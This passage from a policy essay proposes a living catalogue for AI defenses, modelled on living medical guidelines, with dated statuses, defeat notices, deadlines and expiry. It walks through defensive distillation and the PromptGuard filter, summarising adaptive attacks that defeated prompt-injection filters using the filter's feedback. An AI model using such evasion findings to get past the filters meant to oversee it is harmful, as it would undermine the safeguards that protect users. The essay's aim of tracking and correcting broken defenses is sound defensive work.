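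### How medical guidelines stay current

Medical guideline writers also have to turn a large volume of new research into advice that busy people will follow. A study of guidelines from NICE, the UK body that advises the health service on treatment, found that they lasted a median of 60 months. A "living" guideline is faster to update because its editors can change one recommendation as soon as new evidence arrives, without revising the whole document.

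McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024), in *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations*, studied 26 living guidelines that NICE maintained during the pandemic. Staff searched for new research weekly, checked ongoing trials monthly, and watched for other events that could make the advice wrong, such as a drug's withdrawal from the market. Each time, the team discussed whether to change the recommendation. NICE published changes an average of 29 days after deciding to make them. Recommendations lasted a median of 739 days, but those on drugs lasted a median of only 335.

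Australia's COVID-19 taskforce was faster. Its staff searched for new evidence daily and drafted changes for panels of clinicians, and two committees approved the results. According to the Australian Living Evidence Collaboration's *Commonwealth Government COVID-19 Response Inquiry*, new guidance came out an average of 17 days after staff identified the evidence. The Collaboration was asking the government for funding in that document, so it had a reason to present the work favourably. But *The Australian living guidelines for the clinical care of people with COVID-19* (Turner, Elliott and colleagues, 2022) also reports that the taskforce published weekly updates for its first five months.

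This speed required many people and federal funding. After five months, the taskforce had the equivalent of 11 full-time staff, seven panels and more than 200 contributors, who together maintained 66 recommendations. The initial federal grant was A$1.5 million, according to the Australian Department of Health's *$1.5 million to support clinical management of COVID-19*. Contributors also gave more than 26,000 unpaid hours, or about 15 years of full-time work. Federal funding ended in late 2022. The team then limited itself to evidence likely to change a recommendation, as White, Turner and colleagues (2024) explain in *Living methods for living guidelines*. By August 2023 the updates had stopped, according to *Designing, refining and reflecting on 3 years of daily evidence surveillance*.

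A catalogue of AI defenses would probably need less work than this, perhaps about as much as Australia's living guidelines for stroke. The stroke team considers about 350 abstracts a month, which takes 16 hours (Hill, English and colleagues, 2022, *Feasibility of national living guideline methods*). Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,000 papers on adversarial machine learning between 2021 and July 2024, or about 260 a month. At the stroke team's pace, one person could screen a month's papers in about 12 hours. The number of papers has probably grown since then, and reproducing an attack takes much longer than reading an abstract.

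Screening alone would not have fixed the entries on distillation. ETSI and OWASP both cite a paper that broke distillation, but they kept listing the defense with a weak caveat. They also needed a rule about what editors must do once they learn of a successful attack.

Such a rule could be simpler than the ones in medicine, where doctors may need several trials to decide whether a drug works. A single reproducible attack is enough to refute a claim of robustness.

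### Seven mechanisms

The table shows the closest precedent for each mechanism and whether anyone has used it for AI defenses. "Inference" in the last column means the proposal is based on experience in another field.

| Mechanism | Closest precedent | Use for AI defenses |
|---|---|---|
| A dated status for every listed defense | NIST's statuses for ciphers | Partly tried by Robust ML |
| A public notice of defeat linked to the entry | NIST's online notes about errors in its report | Inference |
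| A review after each notice, with a deadline | NICE's reviews after new evidence | Inference |
| Entries that expire unless renewed | ISO/IEC's Publicly Available Specifications | Inference |
| Independent adaptive testing | Studies by Tramèr and colleagues and by Nasr and colleagues | Tried in research, but not as a condition of listing |
| Exam questions tied to catalogue entries | None found | Inference |
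| Enforcement by accreditors, purchasers and auditors | FIPS 140 testing and US government purchasing rules | Inference |

A status could be untested, holding, weakened or defeated. The editors would also give the date, the threat model, the best attack's success rate with and without the defense, and a link to the evidence. "Untested" would mean that nobody except the designers had published an adaptive test.

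Each status should apply to one threat model and one use. This would partly address Eykholt and colleagues' objection to assuming unrealistically powerful attackers. Editors could mark a detector as defeated when the attacker has a private copy of the model, but holding when the attacker must query a monitored service. They could also mark distillation as defeated for robustness without discouraging engineers from using it to shrink models.

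Each notice needs an identifier to refer to, and NIST and MITRE already have part of a numbering system. NIST gives the number NISTAML.036 to attacks that leak information from a user's conversation, and in 2025 it added an index of attacks and mitigations. MITRE's number for model hardening is AML.M0003, but that entry covers four techniques, so a notice about defensive distillation would also appear to cast doubt on adversarial training. MITRE would first have to give each defense its own number.

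The warning should appear on the entry itself, because many people won't read an email about it. The Australian Living Evidence Collaboration reports that recipients opened its bulletins only 50% of the time on average, about twice the industry norm. NIST could start now with its dated online notes on the report by Vassilev and colleagues.

After a notice, editors could have 30 days to put a warning on the entry and 90 days to decide its status. The 30 days roughly match NICE's average, and the 90 days leave time to reproduce the attack. If the editors miss the 90-day deadline, the status should change to "defeated" until they finish the review. Otherwise a broken defense could keep its old status indefinitely because an editor was inactive. To discourage frivolous notices, editors could require working code and proof that the attack stayed within the stated threat model.

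Expiry dates would help when nobody reports that a defense has been defeated. A one-year limit would be close to the median life of NICE's drug advice, though nobody has measured how quickly advice on AI defenses goes out of date. Expiry would achieve nothing if a reissue with no new references, like ETSI's, counted as renewal, so whoever renews an entry should have to search for new attacks and sign the result. An expired entry should stay online, labeled "not reviewed since [date]", because deleting it could remove advice that is still good.

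Independent adaptive testing has the best evidence, since researchers used it to expose most of the failures described earlier, but it is laborious. NIST wants the designers of a new defense to try to break it themselves, but acknowledges that this is often difficult and slow, so evaluations end up less rigorous. Nasr and colleagues urge designers to release their code and make it easy for other people to attack the defense by hand. Catalogue editors couldn't test everything, but they could mark a defense "untested" until an outsider publishes an adaptive test, which would give its designers a reason to find an outside tester.

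A certification body could label each exam question with the number of the catalogue entry it relies on. When a notice appeared, the body would stop scoring the question, then retire or rewrite it once the editors had decided. CompTIA can already write new questions under its existing objectives, so it wouldn't have to wait three years for the next version of the exam. The body could also correct a wrong answer without an expert having to reveal a secret question. Lessons would be harder to correct, because instructors and textbook publishers may never see the notice.

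Accreditors could enforce the system without testing any defenses, by checking whether a certification body had dealt with each notice by the deadline. This is close to the procedural checking they already do. Purchasers could ask vendors to list the defenses they rely on and the current status of each, and auditors could compare that list with the catalogue. Some compulsion may be necessary. NIST observes that formal verification provides strong assurances in fields such as avionics and cryptography, but is so expensive that those fields use it mainly where regulations require it.

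Enforcement should come last. If auditors had enforced MITRE's catalogue in August 2026, they might have accepted defensive distillation as evidence of good security. NIST's testing programme made a similar mistake when it approved products that used Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator with a possible trapdoor.

### Two defenses through the same procedure

The table applies the proposed deadlines to defensive distillation and to PromptGuard, one of the prompt filters that Nasr and colleagues attacked. The dates in the first and third rows are real, and the rest are what the procedure would have required.

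| Step | Defensive distillation | PromptGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Designers publish the defense | November 2015 | May 2025 |
| Editors list it as untested | November 2015 | May 2025 |
| Researchers publish an attack, which serves as the notice | July 2016 | October 2025 |
| Editors add a warning | August 2016 | November 2025 |
| Editors decide the status | October 2016 | January 2026 |
| Certification bodies retire affected questions | October 2016 | January 2026 |
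| Entry expires unless renewed | October 2017 | January 2027 |

In July 2016, the editors would have had good reason to wait before marking distillation as defeated, because Carlini and Wagner had adjusted their first attack to suit distilled networks. Their longer paper removed that doubt in August, within the 90 days, and the editors could then have changed the entry. When they renewed it in October 2017, they could have pointed readers to Mądry and colleagues' form of adversarial training.

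No suitable catalogue existed at the time, since MITRE's ATLAS dates from 2020. If MITRE had used this procedure, ATLAS would have listed distillation as defeated from its first day, and AI CERTs' course writers could have seen that in 2024. With expiry, the March 2021 entry in ETSI's survey would have come up for renewal three times before the July 2024 reissue, and ETSI could have corrected it each time.

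The adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues worked about as well with the PromptGuard filter as without it, but their automated attacker received the filter's confidence score and verdict after each attempt. The editors could therefore mark PromptGuard as defeated against attackers who get that feedback, but they would need other evidence to judge it against attackers who don't. The entry should also say that on Gemini-2.5 Pro the filter made little difference even to the stock attack.

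The January 2026 decision would have come about a month before CompTIA launched SecAI+. CompTIA could have kept prompt firewalls in its objectives while making sure no question presented this one as reliable.

PromptGuard is a product, so its makers can retrain it and release a new version. The old result would not prove that the new version fails, but a vendor shouldn't be able to hide a failure by changing the version number. Each new version would be listed as untested, with a link to the previous result. Defensive distillation doesn't need separate entries for each version, because the attack works against the method itself.

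### Objections to faster updating

The stroke guidelines suggest that editors would not have to revise entries constantly. In *How frequently should "living" guidelines be updated?*, Turner, McDonald and colleagues (2022) asked the experts who maintain those guidelines about 44 topics. For almost two thirds of the topics, new evidence had not changed the recommendations. The experts favored monthly searches in only 5% of their assessments, and most often chose yearly ones. Editors of AI standards could also rank their entries, as White and colleagues did, and watch most closely the defenses that are widely used and likely to be affected by new research.

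The work could still be a burden. In *Is it possible to make 'living' guidelines?*, Wiles, Hibbert and colleagues (2024) found that more than half of the stroke guideline developers who answered said the new process had increased their workload, and that reliance on volunteers threatened its future. That reliance is also a serious concern for OWASP, whose catalogue depends on volunteers. However, 69% of the users surveyed said they trusted the living guidelines more than the old ones, although only about 1% of the mailing list took part.

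Vendors might press editors to be lenient, or file notices against their competitors. The Australian taskforce faced outside pressure to accept weaker evidence for some treatments but not others. White and colleagues say they could resist because they had already published their methods. Editors of AI standards could also publish their criteria before any notice arrives and apply them to every vendor. Making contributors declare their interests and having someone from another organisation reproduce each attack would be better than excluding everyone who works for an AI company, because many of the best attackers work for one. Nasr and colleagues included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one of the filters they broke was Google's Model Armor.

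Weak testers could also pass weak defenses. To guard against this, an organiser could give each testing laboratory a disguised copy of a defense that researchers have already beaten. A laboratory that ran only the stock attack on PIGuard, for example, would wrongly pass it, and the organiser could disregard that laboratory's other verdicts until its testing improved. This check is an inference, and it can't show that a laboratory would break a harder defense. Nasr and colleagues point out that even a good test can't prove a defense secure, so "holding" should always appear with the date of the last serious attempt to break the defense.

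Secrecy is a harder problem, because companies may refuse to describe the safeguards on their frontier models in a public catalogue, where the details could help attackers. But hiding the design may not protect a weak safeguard for long. Google keeps Model Armor's workings private, and Nasr and colleagues still beat it. A company could let an independent auditor examine and attack a safeguard, then publish only the status, date and threat model. Outsiders would have to trust the auditor, so this is weaker evidence than a public attack that anyone can repeat. If publishing an attack would put users at risk, the notice could appear first and the method after a fixed delay. Without a fixed delay, outsiders could remain unable to judge the finding, as they are with the cryptographic weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in December 2026.

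Finally, editors may hesitate to withdraw a defense when they have no replacement. The Australian taskforce had the same problem early in the pandemic, when there was little good evidence for most treatments. It marked many of them "only in research", so doctors knew not to rely on them in ordinary care. An AI catalogue could use a similar label for promising defenses that nobody has tested well, and mark broken ones "defeated". Companies could still run a defeated filter against careless attacks.

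A company can also protect its system without a better filter. NIST suggests that designers assume prompt injection is possible whenever a model reads untrusted text. Designers can divide the work between models with different permissions, or let a model reach untrustworthy sources only through a well-defined interface. If no design makes the system safe enough, the company may have to keep the assistant away from the payment system until someone finds a defense that works.
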